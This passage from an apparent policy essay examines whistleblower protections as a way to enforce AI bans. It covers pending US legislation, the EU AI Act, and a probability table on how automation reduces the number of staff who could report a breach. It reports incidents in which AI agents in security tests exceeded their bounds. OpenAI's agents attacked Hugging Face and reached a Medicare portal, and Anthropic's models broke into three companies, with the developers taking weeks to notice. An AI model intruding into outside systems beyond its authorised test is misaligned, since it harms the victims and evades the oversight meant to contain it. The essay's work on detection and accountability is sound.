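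Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. An employee would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and a company could not use an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court. Grassley tried to get the bill passed quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's prospects as uncertain after the November elections.

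The European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive forbids employers to retaliate. It also covers reports of conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, which would help expose the kind of evasion that Captain Crozier predicted at The Hague. An employee who warned of a danger that no rule addressed would have a weaker case.

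An AI ban could remove part of this problem. Many employees are unprotected because the work that worries them is legal. If a national law prohibited a certain kind of training, employees who reported it would be reporting illegal activity, which ordinary whistleblower laws are much more likely to cover. An international treaty would not have this effect until governments wrote it into their own law. Employees on a classified state project could still go to prison for telling the press.

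Legal protection also works only if employees can show why their employer acted against them. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up will have noticed that.

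### Breaches that the developer did not notice

Researchers can only report what they have seen. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police without knowing who was responsible, then made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack to its own tests, which it did on 20 July and announced the next day. The victim noticed first, as happened with gas and blinding lasers.

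Other delays were longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during security tests that went back to April. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, part of the American public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this about two months later, in August, and notified the government in September.

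These companies employ many safety researchers and had strong reasons to find the problem. They missed it for weeks partly because agents can take many actions without anyone reading the record. A ban on what AI systems may do would therefore depend on someone checking those records. In genetics, by contrast, the person who broke the rule always knew it, and so did some of his colleagues.

The Medicare case also involved a different kind of delay, because OpenAI knew of the access for up to about a month before the government did. Under a treaty, an employee might have to decide during such a delay whether to report the matter outside the company, without knowing whether the managers were investigating it or hiding it. As in genetics, the public cases leave out any breach that nobody found.

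### Fewer people in the room

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. If AI systems take over more of the research, a forbidden project may need fewer people, which would leave fewer who could report it.

Suppose each person who knows about a breach has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If people wrote only a fifth of the code and the number of staff fell in proportion, 40 people would know. The next table gives the chance of a report for different numbers of people, including a case in which better legal protection makes each person three times as likely to report the breach.

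| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 3% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |

The weakest part of this calculation is inferring how many people the company needs from who writes its code. Anthropic's figure measures only the latter, and the company produced the figure itself. Engineers who write less code may spend their time choosing experiments and checking results, in which case as many people as before would know what the company was doing. But they might understand it less well, and someone who approves a machine's work in bulk could help build a forbidden system without realising it.

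The reporters are not independent either. If they all fear the same lawsuit, or all believe that a rival country is cheating, adding more of them helps much less than the table implies. Having many potential reporters protects a ban only where they can speak and expect somebody to listen. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, yet nobody gave the West a full account until Vladimir Pasechnik defected after about 15 years. If each of them had had an independent 1 per cent chance of speaking out, such a long silence would have been practically impossible.

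Automation might leave better evidence for the few employees who remain. AI agents work through written instructions and produce logs, so one employee with access could copy a fuller account of a breach than Pasechnik could give from memory. But a company that wanted to hide the work could restrict access to the logs or delete them. Rules requiring developers to keep such records, and to let people beyond a few managers read them, might therefore help expose breaches as much as a law protecting the person who copies them.
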